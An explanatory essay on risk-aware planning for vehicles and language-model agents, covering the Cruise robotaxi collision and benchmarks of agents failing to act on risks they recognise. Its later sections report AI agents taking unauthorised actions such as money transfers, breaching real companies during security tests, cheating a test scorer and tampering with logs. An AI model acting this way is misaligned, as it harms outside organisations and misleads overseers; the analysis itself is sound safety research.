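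Despite this, the version that used the most likely outcomes won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Yoon and colleagues later ran the version that used all outcomes, which had not competed in 2006, on that year's competition problems. Averaged over the nine kinds of problem, it reached the goal in about 77% of trials, compared with about 54% for the official winner. Its main advantage was speed, since many rivals could not compute a plan for the larger problems in the time allowed.

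The results for single problems from 2004 show where the method works. Each figure is the number of successful trials out of 30.

| Problem | Can a mistake lead to a dead end? | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with possible punctures, roadside help available | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving with possible punctures, spare tyres on one route only | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
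| Travelling by steps that usually fail | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Moving a tower of discs, with a risky shortcut | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Stacking blocks that may explode | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two driving problems are nearly the same, but in one of them the driver can call for a spare tyre, at a penalty. Both versions of the planner succeeded every time when they could call for a spare. When they couldn't, they succeeded in fewer than a quarter of the trials, while another planner reached the goal in all 30.

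Little and Thiebaux (2007) replied in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* that re-planning fails where mistakes lead to dead ends. Suppose a short road has four stretches, each with a 10% chance of a puncture and no spare tyres, and a longer road has spares throughout. The short road succeeds only 66% of the time and the long one always does. FF-Replan takes the short road because, in its simplified version of the problem, it can plan a drive without punctures. It re-plans only when a tyre bursts, and by then no plan can reach the destination.

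Yoon and colleagues concede that some of the program's success in the 2006 driving problems was luck, because it happened to avoid punctures on the routes where choice mattered. They also attribute its success to the competition problems, most of which did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. However, every planner that did reason about probabilities failed on the exploding blocks, so accounting for uncertainty is of little use if the computation never finishes. Yoon and colleagues tried a compromise in which the software simulates each available action several times, uses FF-Replan for the steps after it and compares the average results. Looking ahead even this one step significantly improved performance on the 2006 exploding blocks.

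### How reliable the retreat has to be

At the underpass, the vehicle can find out how deep the water is by driving down the ramp. If the water is shallow, the vehicle continues without delay. If it is deep, backing out and taking the detour adds a delay of 60 minutes in all. With a 0.5% probability of deep water, the expected delay is 0.3 minutes, much less than the 2.05 minutes for measuring the depth from above.

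This assumes that the vehicle can always retreat. Suppose that traffic closes up behind it with probability r, so that in deep water it stalls and loses 1,000 minutes. The expected loss becomes

0.005 × [(1 − r) × 60 + r × 1,000] = 0.3 + 4.7r minutes.

This passes 2.05 minutes when r is about 37%. Driving down is better below that value, and looking first is better above it. If the chance of deep water is above 4%, looking first is better even when the retreat is certain, because the vehicle would have to back out too often.

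The probability r must be estimated for evenings when the water is deep. Traffic might block the ramp on 20% of all evenings but on 60% of flooded ones, because other drivers are also stopping and turning round. A planner that used 20% instead of 60% would drive down when it should look from above.

The vehicle can also spend time waiting to keep its retreat open. Suppose r is 50%, and waiting half a minute for the cars behind to pass lowers it to 10%. The expected loss is then about 1.3 minutes, including the wait, compared with 2.65 minutes for driving down at once. A planner that treats the retreat as either available or unavailable would never find this option.

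### Planners that keep a fallback available

Many vehicles and drones use *model predictive control*, in which the software plans a movement over a short horizon, carries out the first action and plans again. To preserve a fallback, the software computes two plans each time, one towards the goal and one to a *recovery region*, a set of states in which the vehicle can safely remain. Both plans must start with the same action, so the vehicle can take that action without giving up either.

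If a valid fallback exists at one step, another exists at the next. After the shared first action, the rest of the old fallback still leads to the recovery region, and the vehicle can extend it by staying there. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the vehicle always has a way out, even if the software finds no better one. On the ramp, such a planner would stop the vehicle at the last point from which it could still reverse to dry road. The argument assumes that the vehicle moves as the model predicts and that nothing, such as a lorry on the ramp, makes the recovery region unavailable.

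The software also needs time to decide whether to use the fallback. Suppose the vehicle is 20 metres from the water, rolls at 5 metres per second and needs 5 metres to brake. The software then has 3 seconds to decide. If the decision takes 19 seconds, the vehicle has to slow to about 1 metre per second so that it can still stop before the water.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system with a fast detector for unusual scenes and a slower language model that chooses the response. The planner accounts for the language model's delay.

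Before a drone flies, the detector converts descriptions of ordinary scenes into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. During the flight, it does the same for each new scene and measures how similar the new embedding is to the stored ones. It raises an alarm if this similarity is lower than it was for about 95% of the ordinary scenes when each was compared with the rest. The language model then receives a description of the scene and either lets the drone continue or selects a fallback, such as landing in a field.

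While the language model is running, the drone has to keep all its fallbacks open. The planner therefore makes the paths to the recovery regions identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the model may take to answer. In simulation, the drone slowed down and descended along this shared part of the path, which gave the model time to finish. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the model answers within K steps and selects a fallback, the drone reaches the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the planning horizon.

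In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the region chosen by the language model every time. A planner that maintained fallbacks but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. In a demonstration, a real quadrotor flew to an alternative box when another drone occupied its landing box, and hovered in a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. A keyboard on the ground also set off the detector, but the language model correctly let the landing continue.

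The 100% result measures whether the drone reached the chosen region, not whether the choice was right. Sinha and colleagues tested the choices separately, using text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. With this prompting, it took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer on the drone's hardware, while the simulation had allowed 1.5 seconds. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds but called for a fallback in only 82% of dangerous cases and in 28% of harmless ones. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but the proof still depends on a reliable upper limit for the response time.

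The fast detector performed well when its stored scenes resembled the test conditions. In a driving simulator, a version that directly compared camera images raised false alarms for 5% of ordinary scenes. The rate rose to 57% when the stored scenes came only from other routes, because the software treated unfamiliar streets as anomalies. Each false alarm makes the vehicle slow down while it waits for an answer. Sinha and colleagues leave for further work whether the language model selects the correct fallback and what the robot should do if no answer arrives in time.

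### The minimal risk condition

Engineers marked out the drone's landing sites in advance, but a driverless car often has to find a place to stop in traffic. The industry calls the result a *minimal risk condition*. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the SAE J3016 standard defines this as a "stable stopped" condition "to reduce the risk of crash". He points out that the risk does not have to be the lowest possible, and that the standard excludes safety from its scope. A vehicle can therefore meet the definition and still be in a dangerous place.

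Whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicle stops. The delivery vehicle can wait without much danger on dry road above the underpass, but if it stops at the bottom of the ramp while the water is rising, it may soon be unable to leave. A stopped vehicle can also endanger others, as Waymo's cars did when they blocked fire crews during the San Francisco power cut. Pulling over avoids some of these problems but requires the vehicle to move again.

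Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, sorted its vehicles' faults into five "degraded states". In the mildest, the vehicle finished its shift. With more serious faults, it pulled over, or slowed gradually while steering out of places such as intersections. In the worst state, it stopped quickly in its own lane. The ranking measured how well the vehicle could still drive, but not what was around or beneath it, which also determines whether pulling over is safe.

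### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A Cruise robotaxi without passengers struck a pedestrian in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes.

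The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane in about 2.6 seconds, while the robotaxi accelerated. Koopman explains that its software predicted she would be out of the way when it arrived. She then paused in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic in front of her. The table gives times relative to the robotaxi's impact.

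| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software starts to command braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
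| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

Before the first collision, the software had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might collide with each other. Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably would not have avoided her. Koopman argues that the robotaxi had enough time. Exponent's own calculation supports him, because it puts the last moment for a successful braking command at 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, about two seconds after the Nissan did.

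The robotaxi's second movement had a separate cause. Just before impact, the woman was so close to the front of the vehicle that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The collision software therefore placed her at the vehicle's side and mistakenly classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software selected a less severe response and pulled over in the outermost lane.

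The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. According to Exponent, the vehicle would probably have stayed where it was if the software had had either the correct point of impact or a correct map.

After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible pedestrian, so it would have pulled over even if it had recognised the woman as a person. It needed to locate her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the pull-over, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The robotaxi reached 7.7 mph before differences in the rotation of its wheels triggered the final stop. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The wheel check did not depend on locating her, which is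 one reason engineers add monitors separate from the planner.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The pull-over worked as designed, but the software selected it for a situation that did not exist. A proof like the one by Sinha and colleagues would not have prevented this, because it guarantees only that the vehicle can carry out the fallback it has selected, not that the fallback suits the actual situation.

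Koopman recommends reading the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports as the most favourable account of Cruise. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report has large redactions. The findings about the pull-over are still credible, since Cruise had little to gain from admitting that its software misread the impact and used a faulty map.

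Cruise says the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, giving as one reason that the company had not disclosed the pull-over and dragging at a meeting the morning after the incident. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

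### Choosing a fallback after a collision

Koopman recommends that a vehicle stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have preferred to move because it had received intense criticism for robotaxis that blocked traffic. The power cut two years later showed this criticism had some basis. But a vehicle that waits briefly after a collision obstructs traffic much less than hundreds of vehicles waiting at dark traffic signals.

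Even a small probability that someone is under the vehicle can determine whether it should stay or move. Suppose an operator considers driving with a person under the vehicle 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a minute. Moving immediately is then better than waiting a minute only if the probability that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000. The robotaxi had just hit an object that its software treated as a possible pedestrian, and had then lost track of it. That evidence could hardly justify such a low probability, even if a side impact seemed much more likely than a frontal one.

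The balance is different on a railway crossing, or on a ramp where the water is rising, because staying there could also kill someone. The robotaxi faced no such danger. Cruise's remote assistants had video and sound from the robotaxi within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

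## The gap between recognising a risk and acting on it

In the Cruise collision, the software misread the situation and then carried out its fallback as designed. Language-model agents can fail even when they read the situation correctly. An agent may describe a danger accurately in its working notes and still take the dangerous action in the next step.

Suppose the dispatcher's language-model agent receives a report of water in the underpass and a van turning back. A good response requires four abilities.

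| Ability | What the agent does at the underpass |
|---|---|
| Knowing that a kind of action is risky | Answers "yes" when someone asks whether driving into water of unknown depth is dangerous |
| Seeing the risk in this case | Connects tonight's road report with that danger |
| Predicting the consequences | Forecasts that the vehicle may stall and lose 1,000 minutes |
| Changing the plan | Sends the vehicle round by the detour |

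An agent reduces its expected loss only if it changes its plan. If the report raises the probability of deep water from 0.5% to 3%, crossing has an expected loss of 30 minutes, while the detour still adds 10. An agent that switches to the detour saves 20 minutes on average, one that switches half the time saves 10, and one that always crosses saves nothing, even if its forecast was exact.

### Knowing about a risk and seeing it

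Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested knowledge, recognition and behaviour on the same 328 cases. The cases came from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the results of an agent's tool calls. Running several agents on its 144 tasks produced 934 records of agents at work, and an automatic evaluator picked out 524 that contained a risky action. The researchers removed near-duplicates, checked the rest by hand and kept 328.

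They turned each record into three tests:

- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short general description and answers whether the action is risky. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk wants more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
- **Identification.** The model reads the full record, including the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results, and answers the same question.
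- **Execution.** The model takes over just before the risky action and chooses what to do next. Another language model scores the safety of its choice from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
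| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, tied for the best score at identifying risks but chose a fully safe action in fewer than one case in six. Models with higher general user ratings did not have a smaller gap between identifying risks and acting on them. Most of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but later experiments with newer models also found a gap.

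Every test case is risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100% on knowledge and identification. Because Tang and colleagues did not measure false alarms, the near-perfect knowledge scores do not show that the models can tell risky actions from harmless ones.

The selection also lowers the execution scores. Each case was included because an agent had already gone wrong in it, and another agent is likely to go wrong at the same point. The 13% average therefore doesn't measure how often agents complete ordinary tasks safely. However, selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Before any selection, 56% of the 934 records contained a risky action, while the models failed to identify only 22% of the risky records. If agents had avoided every risk they could identify, presumably fewer records would have contained a risky action.

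### A second look by the same model

Since a model identifies risks better than it avoids them, Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model, the verifier, check each proposed action before the agent carried it out. If the verifier found a risk, it wrote a criticism and the agent proposed a different action. Before this check, an "abstractor" rewrote the record as a general description, because the models had done best on those. In one case about sharing financial data, the verifier's criticism without the abstractor was about details such as the date range. With the abstractor, the criticism was that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

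Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test was 14% without help, 45% when the prompt included safety guidelines, and 69% with the verifier and abstractor. Tang and colleagues call the overall gain a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but 55.3 is the rise in the pass rate, in percentage points. The failure rate fell from 86% to 31%, or by nearly two-thirds. Most of the verifier's benefit came from the first round of criticism. The large effect of the guidelines suggests that agents fail partly because they don't look for risks while carrying out a task unless something prompts them to.

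A verifier that blocked every action would also score well on these cases. The only evidence that the tested verifier was more selective is a separate helpfulness score from 0 to 3, which another language model assigned. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score was 0.99 without help, 1.52 with the guidelines and 1.45 with the verifier, so the extra caution did not lower the agent's rated helpfulness. But the score came from the same risky tasks, and it does not show how often the verifier would block a harmless action.

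At the underpass, the rate of false alarms can decide whether a verifier is worth having. If the probability of deep water is 0.5%, then 1,000 crossings include five deep ones and 995 shallow ones. A verifier that stops 90% of the deep crossings saves 4.5 × 990 minutes, or about 4,460. If it also stops 10% of the shallow crossings, the unnecessary detours add about 1,000 minutes, and the operator still saves time overall. If it stops half of them, the detours add about 4,980 minutes, and the operator would do better without it. Both verifiers would score 90% on a test made up only of deep floods.

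### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes harmless cases. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is complete and consistent, and the agent should carry it out. The other task differs by a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools that makes acting wrong, so the agent should *abstain*, meaning decline or ask first.

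The main score, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always refuses passes every version that calls for abstention but fails the others, so it scores zero, as does an agent that always acts. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes both versions with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Paired accuracy across 17 models ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages below come from the scores Liu and colleagues report for each model, and the examples apply their categories to the delivery agent.

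| Reason to abstain | Example for the delivery agent | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | It has no tool for changing a route | 67% | 97% |
| Tool failure | The road-report service returns an error | 56% | 76% |
| Emergent risk | A flood warning arrives during the round | 55% | 74% |
| Missing parameter | The order has no address | 51% | 69% |
| Ambiguous action | "Move the afternoon round" could mean earlier or later | 39% | 53% |
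| High stakes | The instruction would cancel every delivery this week | 36% | 53% |
| Conflicting constraints | The vehicle must leave after three and arrive by three | 33% | 69% |
| Conflicting evidence | One source lists the underpass as open and another as closed | 28% | 40% |

Each category contains only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so a single model's score in one category could easily be off by 15 points. The averages are steadier, and they suggest that agents stop more readily when they lack the means to act than when the reasons for acting are faulty. In the conflicting-constraints category, the models completed about 90% of the versions they should complete but abstained in only 41% of the versions where they should abstain.

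Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same paired accuracy but made different mistakes. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and abstained in 65.4% of those it should have declined. Claude's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. An operator who worries more about the system getting stuck than about it taking a longer route would prefer Claude's pattern.

Within each model, success at completing a task had almost no correlation with success at abstaining from the paired version that should have been left alone, and the correlation was slightly negative on average. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining.

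The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that required such an action and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

### Declining after the damage

Liu and colleagues checked separately whether an agent took the critical action and whether it told the user that it was declining. In 59.9% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent held back and told the user so. In 17.8% it held back without telling the user, and in 19.7% it took the action without saying that it was declining. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had declined.

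Those 115 runs are few, but they include some of the worst outcomes. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each posted an unauthorised $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing. On tasks that required a change, these two models declined too late in about one run in ten.

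Cancelling the original booking first removes the traveller's fallback, much like driving down the ramp into the water before checking the depth. Software can reduce this risk by performing every read-only check before the first step it cannot undo.

When the reason to abstain appeared during the task, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had already returned the relevant information. This figure does not measure how many agents recognised the risk, since a model can receive a line of text without connecting it to a danger. In some runs the model clearly did recognise it. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

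### When no safe action fulfils the request

Refusing is often a poor response to risk, because the agent may be able to do what the user wants in a safer way. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) separates situations that have a safe path from those that don't. It defines F as the set of actions that fulfil the request and S as the set that avoid the particular risk. A safe path exists if some action belongs to both sets.

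If a customer wants a parcel tonight, the detour fulfils the request safely, so it belongs to both F and S. If the customer insists on a delivery time that the agent can meet only by taking the underpass, no action fulfils the request safely, and the agent has to propose a later time, ask the dispatcher or refuse.

Shang and colleagues began with 157 records of agents facing risks that arose in ordinary work, without hostile instructions. They cut the records off at a critical point and varied details of the situation to produce 1,249 items. Each of 20 models then chose the next step for every item. Three language models judged each response by majority vote.

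| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe path exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general-purpose models with public weights | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when no safe path existed. In those situations, the leading models most often proposed an alternative (27% to 31% of cases), while the other general-purpose models more often did what the user asked. When a safe path existed, the leading models rarely refused. Safety-tuned models refused more often than other open models in these situations, so some of their caution was unnecessary.

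Shang and colleagues also graded the notes that each model wrote before acting. The grades, which follow Endsley's account of situation awareness, run from no recognition of the risk to a forecast of its consequences. Models usually acted more safely when they had evaluated the risk in their notes. But even when Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had forecast the harm in its notes, about half of its actions were unsafe. Unsafe actions most commonly occurred when a model mentioned no risk in its notes and did as the user had requested.

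This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that models identify most risks, but the two experiments gave the models different tasks. In the identification test, the researchers asked the model to look for danger. In AURA-Eval, the model received only the user's task and the record so far, as an agent in service usually does.

Small changes in context could reverse a safe decision. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases that a model had handled safely and removed the opportunity for someone to review or stop the action. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. Increasing the number of people or objects affected led to unsafe actions in 14 of 78 cases. In one example, models at first did not send customers' personal data outside the company, but they sent it once the user had authorised the transfer in advance and become unavailable. Some people would regard the authorisation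 as permission, so this example tests more than the loss of a reviewer. Still, an agent should generally become more careful when nobody can correct its mistakes, and many of these agents became less careful.

The action results are more reliable than the recognition grades. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judges on 79% of the safety verdicts but only 68% of the recognition grades. The experiment covers only the agent's next step, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have corrected itself later.

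### Giving the agent a forecast

If agents often fail to notice danger by themselves, software can supply a forecast. A *predictive guardrail* estimates the consequences of a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements modelled on existing systems:

- **No forecast.** The agent relies on its own reasoning.
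- **Optional advice.** The agent may submit a proposed action to a *world model*, here a language model that predicts what the action would lead to. The agent can ignore the reply.
- **A gate.** The software sends each eligible action to the world model and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then has to propose another action, which goes through the same check.

Each of the four models tested also served as its own world model. In the office tasks, agents had to respect limits on tools, files and information. The safety score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, and the completion score includes partial credit.

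| Model | Safety: none / advice / gate | Completion: none / advice / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety score of all four models, while optional advice raised it for two and lowered it for the other two. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most from the gate, but its task completion fell by 8 points. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and used other models for the forecasts, the advice again lowered safety and the gate again raised it.

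The results for simulated household tasks were less encouraging. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety and the percentage it completed at all.

| Model | Safe completion: none / advice / gate | Any completion: none / advice / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
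| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

Only Gemini completed more tasks safely with the gate. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional advice in the household tasks, yet its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower when the advice was available. Forecasts cannot have caused that drop, although the description of an extra tool might have affected the model.

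When agents did consult the world model, they often changed their proposed action without making it safer. In the office tasks, they changed it after 88% to 95% of its replies, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0% to 20%, depending on the model.

The gate was also expensive. The cost of running a language model depends largely on how many tokens, or units of text, it processes. An average office task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts (the baseline), 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate, 6.3 times the baseline. In the household tasks, the gate used 3.2 times the baseline, while advice, which agents seldom requested there, added only 2%.

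### Forecasts further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately. They gave seven models the beginning of a recorded task and the proposed next action, and asked them to predict whether a particular later step would break a safety rule. That step could be up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and up to three in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

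*Accuracy*, the share of correct predictions, is misleading here because most steps are safe. A model that labels every step safe can have high accuracy, but its *recall*, the share of risky steps it detects, is zero.

For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step even though accuracy changed little. They also became worse at naming the rule the agent would break. But one model, Qwen-AgentWorld, kept fairly stable recall when it predicted the distant step directly, and some results in the household tasks improved again at the last step.

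Forecasting risk is difficult partly because the model must also predict the agent's own actions. To assess the risk at the fourth step, it first has to predict what the agent will do at the second and third. A wrong prediction about a harmless choice can make the risk forecast wrong too. At the underpass, a world model might correctly predict that deep water stalls the vehicle but miss the danger because it predicted that the agent would take another road.

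### When the forecast is false

Zhao and colleagues then altered the world model's replies to test whether the gate's benefit depended on what the forecasts contained. These are the results for Qwen in the office tasks.

| Reply from the world model | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
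| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The highest safety score, a perfect one, came from Gemini with deliberately reversed forecasts, but its completion score was 4.7. An agent that completes almost nothing has few chances to break a rule. Pairing tasks that call for action with tasks that call for abstaining, as AgentAbstain does, would show that this safety comes from inaction, because the agent would fail nearly every task it should complete.

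Zhao and colleagues changed the forecasts in five ways. Four of these changes, including the use of irrelevant text, kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block the right actions. These tests show that Qwen's safety gain did not require a sensible explanation, but they do not show that the prediction itself was useless. The explanation seems to have helped Qwen complete its work, since the completion score fell by more than 10 points without it. For Gemini, irrelevant text lowered both the safety and completion scores.

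Trying the action in a copy of the environment replaces the forecast with an observed result. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 with normal forecasts to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7, but Qwen and GLM gained nothing in safety. Violations remained with all three models because a trial of one action can't show what the agent will do next.

The agents' notes suggest that a forecast can make matters worse by giving false reassurance. One agent had prepared a compliance report and, because filing was irreversible, checked it with the world model first. The model returned a risk score of zero, so the agent took the absence of a warning as confirmation that the report was safe and filed it unchanged. The evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

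In a household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation did not allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's notes still mentioned the live strip, but it set the risk at 0.45, below the gate's limit of 0.7. The agent then poured, even though both it and the guardrail had identified the hazard and their only remedy had failed.

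### Agents that reached real systems

An agent can send a delivery vehicle into deep water for three reasons. It may treat a report of flooding as routine and fail to notice the danger. It may note that the road is flooded but keep the route anyway. Or it may misread the situation, for example by believing that the report is part of a training exercise in which no vehicle will move. A reminder to look for risks helps with the first failure, and a gate helps with the second. Neither helps much with the third if both rely on the same mistaken belief.

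In 2026, misreadings of this kind had consequences outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during "capture the flag" exercises, security tests in which the contestant breaks into a practice target. The exercises should have run in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*).

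Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. Breaking in was the task, so knowing that it is harmful to attack a real company would not have stopped them unless they also recognised that this target was real and therefore outside the exercise. Paganini reports that the models behaved differently from one another once evidence emerged that the target was real.

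The initial assumption was reasonable, because almost every such test does take place in a simulation. The difficulty is deciding how much contrary evidence should make an agent stop. Suppose that one test in 10,000 reaches a real system, and that the agent finds a clue, such as a working customer login, that is 100 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. The probability that the target is real is then only about 1%. But if attacking a real organisation is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly abandoning a test, the agent should stop whenever that probability exceeds about 0.1%. It should therefore stop in this case, even though it is about 99% sure that the target is simulated. If an agent gives a real target a probability of zero, no evidence will make it stop.

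Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Most runs may never have come near a real system, so the rate of one in 23,500 doesn't measure how often the models misjudge real targets. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic identified it only in the review that began on 23 July, so people had also missed the problem for about three months.

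In a different case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over several days during a security test in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the hack on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved. Within four hours, the agents had developed a general way to cheat in the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats.

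The agents that tried to trick the scorer evidently expected it to reject their results, so they had probably recognised that they were breaking the rules of the test. But they could have understood this without recognising that Hugging Face's systems were real and off limits.

At least one agent recognised the problem and took no part. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* quotes the agent's notes, in which it inferred that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets, and described this as malicious. An agent in that test could therefore judge the activity correctly and act on that judgement, but one example does not show how many others judged it the same way and joined in anyway.

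The records are imperfect evidence. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, and an agent's notes may not reveal everything that influenced its actions. The investigators spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The same LessWrong reader objected to the terms of access and called for the kind of independence that US transport-accident investigators have.

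## Self-assessment when an adversary wants it wrong

The Claude models that broke into real companies misread their situation because of a configuration error. An adversary can cause such misreadings on purpose. At the underpass, the gang that strips stranded vehicles wants the delivery vehicle's software to mistake deep water for shallow, and the rival courier wants the opposite error. Either can do the most damage as an *adaptive adversary*, an opponent who knows how the system assesses risk and chooses actions accordingly.

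### The argument from controlled observations

A simple argument suggests that self-assessment must fail against such an opponent:

1. A system's self-assessment depends on its observations.
2. The adversary controls some of those observations.
3. The adversary can make a dangerous situation produce the observations of a safe one.
4. The assessment therefore cannot tell the two situations apart.

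Software that receives the same input in two situations computes the same risk for both, and the same confidence in that risk. If the gang can reproduce the exact picture of a shallow puddle, the five networks in an ensemble will agree about the fake as closely as they do about the real one.

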